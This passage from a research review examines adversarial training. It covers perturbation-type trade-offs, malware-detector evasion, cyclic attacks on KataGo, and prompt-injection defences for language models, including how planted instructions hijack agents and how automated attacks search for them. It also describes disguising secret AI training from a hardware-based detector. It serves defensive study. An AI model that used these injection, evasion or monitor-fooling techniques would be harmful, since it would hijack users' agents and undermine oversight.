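There is less evidence about photographs at ImageNet scale. Tramèr and Boneh cite work by Kang and co-workers, who found that ImageNet networks trained on one of the three norms were not robust to the others. They also cite other groups' tests on random damage such as blurring, in which no classifier coped best with every kind of damage.

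Some inputs are made from scratch rather than by altering an image. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen digit at least 90% probability. Both an ordinary network and the adversarially trained one gave high probabilities to digits in images that a person could not read. Adversarial training cannot train a network on such inputs, because it takes the correct label from an original image and these inputs have no original.

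### Training on several types at once

The obvious reply is to include more types of perturbation in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing it, and both begin by running a separate inner attack for each type on every training image:

- **Average:** the network trains on all the resulting examples, which lowers the average loss over the types.
- **Max:** the network trains only on the example with the highest loss, which lowers the loss against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image.

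Strong ℓ₁ attacks existed but were too slow to run throughout training. The ℓ₁ version of PGD is also inefficient, because the steepest ℓ₁ step changes only one pixel value. Tramèr and Boneh wrote a faster attack that changes a chosen percentage of the values in each step, picking those with the largest gradients. The network overfitted when that percentage was the same in every attack, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20% each time.

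They scored each network against the worst type for each image. The last column is the best that one network could do if robustness to one type never came at the expense of another:

| Data and perturbation types | Best network trained on one type | Average | Max | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
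| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on several perturbation types clearly works better than training on one. The choice between the two methods hardly matters. The max method scored higher in all four comparisons, but by no more than 2.5 points, and with 1,000 test images a difference of that size could be due to chance.

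In three of the four cases, the shortfall from the last column is 5 to 8 points. The 19-point shortfall on MNIST has another cause as well. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same threshold filters as the ℓ∞ network, and these filters kept the inner attack from finding damaging ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ perturbations. The max-trained network had 75.7% accuracy against ℓ₂ PGD but 56.0% against all the ℓ₂ attacks together. This is the degenerate minimum from the previous section, where training succeeds by weakening its own attack, and here it happened with a many-step attack.

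Networks trained on a single norm seem to have avoided this problem by luck. The ℓ∞ network had higher accuracy against ℓ₂ PGD (78.1%) than the network trained on ℓ₂ PGD (74.7%), so the ℓ₂ network would have met its training objective better by learning the thresholds. Instead, it learned a solution that was less accurate against ℓ₂ PGD but much more robust to other ℓ₂ attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on two types of perturbation reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, so the main difficulty was generalising to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training examples because they could not learn features that survive both attacks. They also found that, for most test images, the networks were robust either to every type of perturbation or to none.

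Training computation grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types, because each type needs its own inner attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes a successor, MSD, which builds one perturbation and chooses the most damaging norm at each step. It also warns that the accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's networks might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, citing the lack of any mention of restarts. The later version of their paper reports 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10 for the main gradient attacks, so the warning probably refers to an earlier draft.

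### Why the types conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind of perturbation can unavoidably conflict with robustness to another. They used the artificial task from the section on accuracy, in which the first input number (+1 or −1) matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 other numbers are each shifted by an average of 0.03 in the label's direction. One attacker can change every number by up to 0.06 (an ℓ∞ limit), while another can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (an ℓ₁ limit).

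The ℓ∞ attacker can make all the weak numbers lean the wrong way but can't flip the first number. The ℓ₁ attacker can flip the first number from +1 to −1 but can do almost nothing to the weak numbers, which add up to about 300. Now compare two attacked inputs:

1. An input labelled +1, after the ℓ∞ attack, usually has +1 as its first number, and its weak numbers lean towards −1.
2. An input labelled −1, after the ℓ₁ attack, usually has +1 as its first number, and its weak numbers lean towards −1.

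An input from one class under the ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as an input from the other class under the ℓ₁ attack, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%. A classifier that reads only the first number in the input has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 5% under the ℓ₁ attack, while one that averages the weakly predictive numbers has 0.1% and 99.9%. No classifier can average more than 50% across the two attacks, which is also the average for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

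They proved a similar result for rotations and shifts by arranging the input numbers in a grid, so that a small movement can hide the informative number among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the informative number fails when that number moves, and one that ignores every place the number could move to must rely on the weak numbers, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. Shifts of up to 3 pixels give 49 such places. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as the number of places grows.

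The proofs cover one simple task, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the results extend to photographs. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that any conflict is much milder for photographs, since one network kept about 61% accuracy against both norms.

### Mixing two types in one attack

An attacker can combine types of perturbation on one image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that split the perturbation budget between types, for example half the allowed rotation followed by half the allowed ℓ∞ noise.

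An attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between two norms if the classifier is linear. The worked example from the section on regularisation had weights (2, −1, 0.5), and an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25 reduced its margin by 0.875. An ℓ₁ attacker does best to change only the input with the largest weight, so an ℓ₁ attack of size 0.4 reduces the margin by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Spending half the budget on each reduces it by about 0.84, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. Neural networks are roughly linear close to an image, and the mixed attack only slightly lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

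Rotations don't combine with noise in this way, and mixing the two reduced accuracy much more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although training had covered both types separately.

### Malware detectors

Malware gives a more realistic test, because an attacker has to produce a program that still runs. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector called AdvDA, which turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image. Malware changes quickly, so AdvDA updates every month, using older labelled programs and 500 recent ones. The researchers retrained it on two very different kinds of attack:

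- **PGD** changes every pixel of the image slightly. It has full access to the model, but the resulting image need not correspond to any working program.
- **MalGuise** edits the program itself. It reroutes function calls through added code that does nothing, and the program behaves as before. It sees only the detector's score and searches for the edits that lower it most.

They tested each detector on the next month's malware, five times in all. The first two columns of results give the share of detected malware that escaped after the attack:

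| Training | Escaped with PGD, ε = 8/255 | Escaped with MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise on recent programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on old and recent programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The detectors trained on MalGuise had no protection against PGD. Training on PGD helped little against MalGuise. The table shows the most robust of three PGD methods, and the other two scored between 11.6% and 15.0%, about the same as no defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different shapes of the changes, since PGD alters every pixel a little and MalGuise alters a few places a lot.

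The size of the perturbation mattered as well as its type. The detector trained on PGD at 2/255 missed 3.2% of the malware perturbed at that size, but 75.9% at 8/255.

The PGD result is more certain than the MalGuise result. MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time to begin with, and that rate varied by about 9 points from month to month, so a modest transfer effect would be hard to see. The researchers counted only malware that all nine detectors in the study caught before the attack, which left as few as 54 programs in one test. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, and the researchers think it did worse against AdvDA because AdvDA's image network smooths away small local edits.

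The MalGuise training examples were also a stored attack, made in advance against the undefended detector. Contrary to the pattern in the previous section, they helped against a new search on the retrained detector. Perhaps this is because the attack can make only one kind of edit, so it has fewer alternatives after retraining. However, when the stored examples included older programs, the retrained detector missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware and took 77 times as long to prepare as an undefended update.

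Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors side by side, each trained on one attack, and raising an alarm if either detects an attack, but they did not test this. It would probably catch more attacks, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

### Agents trained at one size

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and an attacker can disturb it at every step. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running. The attacker added a perturbation of length η to the agent's observations, in the direction that most reduced the expected reward.

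An agent that could already run continued its training under attack in three ways. Agents trained with a fixed perturbation size η were robust at that size, but much less so at clearly smaller or larger ones. Drawing η at random at each step gave robustness over a wider range. Adjusting η to the agent's situation gave the best results.

The adjustment is needed because an attack that is too strong can make the task impossible. If the attacker blinds an agent while it crosses a narrow bridge, even a perfect agent fails, and training teaches it nothing. The researchers therefore limited the attack so that the agent could still earn the worst-case reward plus a fraction α of the gap between that and the undisturbed reward. If those rewards were 2,000 and 10,000, an α of 0.6 would mean the agent could still earn 6,800. A second network estimates the reward for 40 possible attack sizes to find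 the largest that meets this condition, and training samples sizes mostly below it. With α = 0.6, the agent did better than those trained on random sizes at every η tested, and also when there was no attack.

The experiments cover one main task, with three training runs per setting, and test only attacks on observations. The attacks were not tailored to the finished agents, so the experiments show a wider range of robustness only against standard attacks.

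Surprisingly, the fixed-size agents also failed at smaller sizes, although Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers did not. The inner attack probably explains the difference. The attack on the robot takes one step of length exactly η, so a fixed-size agent never trains on anything smaller. PGD starts at a random point and can stop anywhere in the perturbation set, so its search includes smaller perturbations. Two other results fit this explanation. Malware detectors trained with PGD at 8/255 generally did better at 2/255 than those trained at 2/255, and Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which trained on one-step attacks, were robust only to a single ε until the researchers varied it. A developer who wants robustness at every size up to ε therefore needs either to use an inner attack that covers the smaller sizes or to draw the sizes at random.

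## Can a defender keep up by retraining on each new attack?

When attackers move to a perturbation that training did not cover, the developer can add the new attack to the training data. The work then goes in rounds:

1. An attacker, or a tester working for the developer, searches for inputs that the current model gets wrong.
2. The developer gives these inputs their correct labels and adds them to the training data.
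3. The developer retrains the model.
4. The attacker searches again, now against the retrained model.

PGD training generates new adversarial examples before every weight update, but always with the same attack method. When a defender retrains on each new attack, the attacker can change method between rounds, and a round can last months. Retraining usually stops the attack that prompted it, but whether the defender keeps up depends on how much effort the next attack takes.

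### Measuring the attacker's cost

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose a measure they call training-compute robustness. It is the least computing needed to train an attacker that beats the model in a stated share of games, using no more computing per move than the model does. This can be divided by the computing used to train the model to give a ratio. For a share of 50%, the ratio can't exceed 1, because repeating the model's own training produces an equal opponent, which wins half the time.

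As with robust accuracy, an experiment can only give an upper limit on this measure, because a more efficient attack may exist. The measure also assumes that the attacker can run the model on any input but can't see its weights. An attacker with the weights could win half the games with no further effort by playing a copy of the model against it.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these studies, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

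Go should be a favourable case for a defender. Tseng and colleagues point out that the attacker can only make legal moves, the game is adversarial by nature, and there is no inherent trade-off between clean and robust performance.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers by having them play a frozen copy of KataGo. When an attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

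The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A second round of attack training took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as the first, although part of that went into beating KataGo with search. This round produced the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. The attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Most amateurs can beat the attacker.

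### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues, and then Tseng and colleagues, attacked the retrained networks. The last column gives the training each new attacker needed on top of the attacker it started from:

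| KataGo network | Time spent on adversarial training | New attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Additional attacker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 293 GPU-days |

Retraining worked well against the attacks it included. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. After the developer added positions from the December 2023 attack, that attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. But each time, further training of the attacker produced another cyclic attack that worked.

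After the May 2023 result, Wang and colleagues noted that the attack had needed more computing per point of win rate than the original one. They thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the computing required. The next two rounds don't support this, because the attackers needed less additional training and won more often. KataGo wasn't necessarily getting easier to beat, though. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because they moved it through a long series of intermediate opponents. KataGo's adversarial training was also very light, so more of it might have increased the computing an attacker needed.

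Tseng and colleagues also found another kind of attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, with 6% as much training as KataGo. After KataGo's developer added the attack to the training positions, it won none of 200 games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then ran a more intensive version themselves, over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. Then they trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

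Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, eighteen times as many. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits.

The attacker's compute did not rise steadily over the nine rounds, which took 238, 439, 273, 1,195, 862, 304, 491, 308 and 1,005 GPU-days. These figures are a rough guide to the compute an attack needs, because the researchers decided when to stop each run and some runs ended with weak attackers. They also think about 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days in the fourth round were unnecessary.

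The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training it, including all the earlier attackers in the series, took 26% as much compute as training the final KataGo. The last round alone took less than 4%. An attacker who already has the previous attack therefore needs much less compute than one who starts from scratch.

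They also trained two new attackers without access to the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and their progress had stalled. The original cyclic attack, once it worked, had quickly carried over to high numbers of visits. This is the best evidence in the Go experiments that repeated retraining makes a new attack harder, but it is not conclusive, because the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its winning strategy.

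Retraining had a cost in ordinary play too. The original network beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

All nine attackers used a cyclic group, varying its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time. KataGo learned to handle each version without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's type of network was the cause by training a Go program built on a vision transformer. A cyclic attack still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so they suspect the cause is self-play training or deep learning in general.

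Attacking can also be easier than the computing costs suggest. A Go expert on Wang et al.'s team learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a program. Once someone has found an attack that people can learn, the next attacker has little need to run a computer search for one.

### Malware detectors

Security companies face attackers who change their methods, and the malware detector from the previous section already updates every month. An early experiment gave little reason for confidence in retraining. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, a 2016 paper, reports that an attack succeeded on 73% of malware before retraining and 67% after retraining on 100 adversarial samples. With more samples, the success rate rose again, to as much as 79%.

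Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, got much better results by repeatedly retraining detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack they used, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It keeps the versions that the detector scores as least suspicious, and uses a sandbox (an isolated test computer) to check that the file still does harm. Each search produces 48 variants per generation, for up to 20 generations.

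In every round, they ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the successful evasions to the training data as malicious, and retrained. They then ran a new EvadeML search on 100 other files to see how many the detector still caught:

| Detector | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% |
| PDFRate, with numerical features | 2% | 96% |

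For SL2013, retraining stopped after ten rounds because EvadeML could find no new evasions of the 40 files. The attack began to fail clearly only after the sixth round, so a developer who had stopped after two or three might have concluded that retraining doesn't work. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

These gains were against EvadeML, but the detectors retrained on it proved "quite fragile" when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. One of those attacks rewrites names inside the PDF in a different notation, so that "/JS", which marks JavaScript code, becomes "/#4a#53".

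Retraining held up better across attacks when Tong and colleagues ran the attack on the detector's list of features instead of on real files, and barred it from changing what they call conserved features. An attacker can't change these without breaking the malware. One example is the path to the script that runs when someone opens the file. Conserved features limit the attacker in the next round as well as the current one.

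Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, applied a similar idea to a machine-learning component of a well-known commercial antivirus. The component reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox. An attacking agent learned by trial and error which changes would get a program past the detector, choosing only from changes that keep the program working. Over several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

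The result covers only the changes on the researchers' list. They left out attackers who rewrite a program's source code because they considered attackers who modify finished programs a more realistic threat. Both malware studies suggest that retraining can catch up when the attacker has a limited set of moves and the defender can list them. The rules of Go also limit the moves, but there are far too many possible games to cover.

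### Forgetting earlier attacks

A model that trains on the newest attack can lose its protection against older ones. There was no sign of this in the nine-round Go experiment, where each version of KataGo beat the latest attacker and almost all the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. Those games remained as an unplanned side effect of how much data KataGo keeps.

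In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on four attacks in turn, starting with FGSM and ending with PGD. They found that the classifiers were most likely to lose robustness to the earliest attacks. In each later stage, they therefore made 80% of the perturbed images with the current attack and the other 20% with all the previous ones. They report average gains in robust accuracy of 6.2 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods.

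Keeping every old attack makes the training data larger each round. In continual robust training, the developer avoids starting again by continuing from the existing weights when a new attack appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adds a penalty to the loss so that a network does not become too specialised in one attack. Without the penalty, a network trained on an attack called Kaleidoscope had 84.9% accuracy against that attack, an average of 34.6% across twelve attacks, and zero when each image was tested against whichever of the twelve was most effective on it. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the figures were 65.0%, 43.3% and 6.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 72.0%. The penalty gives the developer a better starting point for the next attack, but makes the network much less accurate against the present one.

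### When does the process settle?

Rock-paper-scissors shows how retraining can go on forever. Suppose the defender always plays rock. The attacker finds paper, so the defender retrains to play scissors. The attacker then finds rock, the defender retrains to play paper, the attacker finds scissors, and the defender retrains to play rock again. Each retraining beats the attack it was meant for, but no attack takes more effort than the one before.

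The cycle stops if each side responds to the whole history of the other's play instead of the latest move, and plays a mixture of its own past strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture approaches one-third of each move, which no opponent can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Wang and colleagues cite proofs, in a line of work going back to George Brown in 1951, that idealised forms of self-play reach such an equilibrium. Keeping old attacks in the training data is a partial version of responding to the whole history.

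Real training falls short of the ideal because it never finds a perfect reply. The cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, although some researchers had expected few such rock-paper-scissors cycles among very strong Go players. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play explores too little because the opponent always chooses moves the same way as the learner.

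Some methods follow the theory more closely. Policy-space response oracles keep a population of strategies, compute the equilibrium mixture among them, train a new strategy against that mixture, and add it to the population. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Both groups of researchers recommend trying such methods, but neither tested them against cyclic attacks.

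Retraining the PDF detectors on each new attack must eventually end, but the limit is too large to matter in practice. SL2013 describes a file with 6,087 yes-or-no features, which allows about 10¹⁸³² different descriptions, and each round must add at least one new description or stop. The process stopped after ten rounds because one search method could no longer find successful attacks for 40 files.

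### An endless chase or a rising price?

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, call adversarial training "a never-ending defense". They retrained a classifier of breast-tissue images on stored adversarial examples. The retrained classifier resisted 90% of the known examples, but they could easily make new ones that fooled it. Their phrase fairly describes what they tried, but they retrained only the last layers of the network, on a fixed set of examples, and SL2013 would also have looked hopeless after a single round.

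Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, because none of their defences withstood a newly trained attacker. The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack, which gives some support to the opposing view that retraining doesn't have to stop every attack if it makes attacks take enough time and resources.

I think the disagreement arises because attackers can reuse more of an old attack in some cases than in others. KataGo's attackers started from the previous attack and needed to change only a few details, so the new attack took little effort. Retraining makes attacks take much more effort if it forces the attacker to find a new kind of weakness each time. A vendor can test for this by holding one kind of attack out of training and testing on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses this test on a classifier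 that detects secret training of AI models from hardware readings. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise the secret training and retrained the classifier on them. They also added measurements that an evader can't suppress without aborting the training, much like Tong and colleagues' conserved features.

A defender can also interfere with the attacker's search for adversarial examples. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues kept a record of recent inputs and raised an alarm when someone submitted many similar images, a sign of such a search. The alarm caught 99.5% of these searches but none of the adversarial examples that already existed. It also can't detect a search that an attacker runs on a private copy of the model, as the attackers of KataGo did.

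## Does adversarial training protect language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to manipulate, but most of the evidence comes from the developers of the defences, and several early successes did not hold up against stronger attacks. Attackers exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model write something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or running code.

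### What replaces the correct label?

A language model's answer is a whole text, so the developer needs to label each attack with the text the model should have written. For a jailbreak attempt, that text is a refusal. For a prompt injection, it is a response that completes the user's original task and ignores the planted instruction. A refusal would be wrong there because the user asked for nothing harmful.

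Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used the undefended model instead of human writers to produce these texts. Suppose a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a file, which names an omelette but also contains a question about the origins of yoga. The undefended model answers the request using the file without the yoga question, and its omelette recipe becomes the desired response. It also answers the yoga question alone, which gives the undesired response. As with the panda photograph, the label comes from the unaltered input. The undefended model doesn't need to be secure, because it never receives the two instructions together.

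This label is correct only if the user wants the model to ignore instructions in the file. Someone who asks an agent to work through a to-do list wants it to follow the list. The prompt-injection defences described below assume that the software marks which parts of the input the model should take instructions from, and they train the model to ignore instructions anywhere else.

### Why text is harder to search than images

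Text has no agreed perturbation set, because the number of changed words doesn't show whether the meaning has changed, and a planted instruction need not resemble anything in the original document. Developers therefore limit where the attacker can write rather than how much can change. For prompt injection, the usual rules let the attacker put any text into the outside material but not change the user's request. Jailbreaks have no such boundary, because the attacker writes the request.

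Attacks on text are harder to find than attacks on images. An image attacker can follow the gradient, but with text a program has to try many candidates, have the model answer each one, and judge the answers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this takes a lot of computation inside a training loop. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the fastest gradient-guided methods take about one minute of GPU time per example. The number of possibilities doesn't explain the difference, because a CIFAR-10 image has far more allowed versions at ε = 8/255 than the 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

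### Training on stored attack texts

The cheapest design prepares the attack texts once. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, did this in four steps:

1. Separate the user's request from outside material with reserved markers, and delete anything in the outside material that imitates them.
2. Take an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and add an unrelated instruction to the outside material in some of the examples.
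3. Keep the answer to the original instruction as the label.
4. Train the model on the altered and unaltered examples together.

After adversarial training, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Two automated attacks that were not in the training data succeeded 9% and 58% of the time, down from 97% on an undefended Llama model. The model lost little or no helpfulness on a general test of instruction following.

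A later method, SecAlign, trained the model to prefer the desired response to the undesired one. Its developers reported almost no loss of helpfulness, but the Meta-SecAlign researchers found a severe loss when they applied it to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on AgentDojo, where an agent does office tasks such as handling email and bank payments, and on SEP, a set of short text tasks with planted instructions:

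| Training | Office tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Planted text always last, model's own answers as labels | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Planted text first or last, labels from an old OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Planted text first or last, labels from GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
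| Meta-SecAlign: planted text first or last, model's own answers | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes replied with nothing at all. A model that does nothing is also hard to hijack, so the 0% in the second row is not good evidence that the defence works. Label leaking in image networks is a similar error, because there too the model learned a by-product of how the developer made the examples.

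The source of the labels mattered as much as the position. Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on another model's labels, even a better model's, mostly learns to imitate the other model's style. They could not fully explain why Meta-SecAlign completed more tasks than the undefended model. The gain appeared only with Llama 3.3 70B, and three other models each lost one to two points on the same test.

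These were fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an attack that uses the model's gradients, which succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended 70B model and 98.1% against the undefended one. They state that strong adaptive attacks still defeat Meta-SecAlign. In October 2025, Nasr and co-workers re-evaluated it with adaptive attacks, which succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for attacks on a static benchmark.

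### Regenerating the attacks during training

Meta-SecAlign trained on simple attacks written in advance, and image networks trained that way also fail against new ones. Chen and colleagues built SecPO to bring the search into the training loop:

1. Take a batch of tasks and plant an instruction from another example in each.
2. Ask a second language model for eight new versions of each planted instruction.
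3. Run the model in training on all of them.
4. Have a third language model score, from 1 to 10, how far each answer follows the planted instruction.
5. Keep the most effective version and return to step 2, 30 times in all.
6. Update the weights on the final version, with the undefended model's answer to the clean input as the desired response.

Each example gets 240 attempts, so the 19,157 training examples require about 4.6 million answers from the model and as many judgements. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, not counting the computation used by the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. The researchers also saved the finished attacks and used them to train the larger Qwen3.6 27B, which took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, about a fifth of the GPU time used for Llama.

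SecPO also changes the loss. Let d be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired response, minus the same logarithm for the undesired one. Both SecAlign and SecPO minimise

softplus(−β(d − d₀))

where β is 0.1 in SecPO's training and d₀ is the value of d for the undefended model. SecAlign measures d₀ on the attacked input, where the undefended model tends to follow the planted instruction. SecPO measures it on the clean input.

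Suppose d₀ is −40 on the attacked input and +80 on the clean one. If training raises the model's own d on the attacked input to +80, the model prefers the desired response as strongly as the undefended model does without an attack. SecAlign's loss is then softplus(−12), or about 0.000006, so training has practically stopped. SecPO's loss is softplus(0), or 0.69, so training continues. At the start of training, when d is −40, SecPO's loss is 12 and SecAlign's is 0.69. SecPO therefore puts more weight on the examples where the planted instruction had the most effect.

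The researchers tested the models with three automated attacks that they had not used in training. Two made up to 800 attempts per example, and the third, PISmith, made ten:

| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama 8B, simple stored attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 8B, regenerated attacks, SecAlign's loss | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
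| Llama 8B, regenerated attacks, SecPO's loss | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B, simple stored attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 27B, attacks saved from Llama, SecAlign's loss | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 27B, attacks saved from Llama, SecPO's loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Stronger training attacks and the new loss both helped. Training on attacks saved from a small model protected a larger one surprisingly well, given how badly stored attacks work for images. The likely reason is that a language model can learn to take no instructions from outside material, and this one rule covers many attacks. An image network has no such rule to learn, because every pixel carries both the picture and the attack.

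Other results fit this explanation. The training examples were single text tasks with no agents, but the robustness carried over to AgentDojo. With up to 800 attempts per case, the Genetic attack succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%) against Qwen with SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The robustness also carried over to instructions hidden in pictures. An attack on pictures with 1,600 attempts never succeeded against SecPO for any of its three goals, but succeeded 77–100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

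The attacks also became more expensive. Among the AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

Papers on language models call an attack adaptive if it searches for new wording against the defended model. Under the stricter definition used for image classifiers, the Genetic, TAP and PISmith tests are not adaptive, because they use published algorithms that were not redesigned for SecPO. The main tests also assume that the attacker can't see the weights. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks using the weights produce unreadable text, which a filter can catch.

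*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), another defence from the same group, shows how much depends on the choice of attack. It still trains on simple stored attacks, but gives the model feedback on each token. The model answers an attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean input, scores every token of the answer. Training discourages tokens to which the copy gives a low probability. If an answer does the user's task and then obeys the planted instruction, only the second part gets a bad score.

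PISmith succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Two months later, the SecPO paper tested SecOPD with the Genetic attack, which succeeded 86.7% of the time. Retraining SecOPD on SecPO's saved attacks reduced that success rate to 34.4%. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of Berkeley worked on StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD, so tests of SecPO by other groups would be valuable.

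### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

An inner attack takes less compute if it changes the model's internal numbers instead of the words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers turn these into further lists, called activations. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods work on them as they do on pixels.

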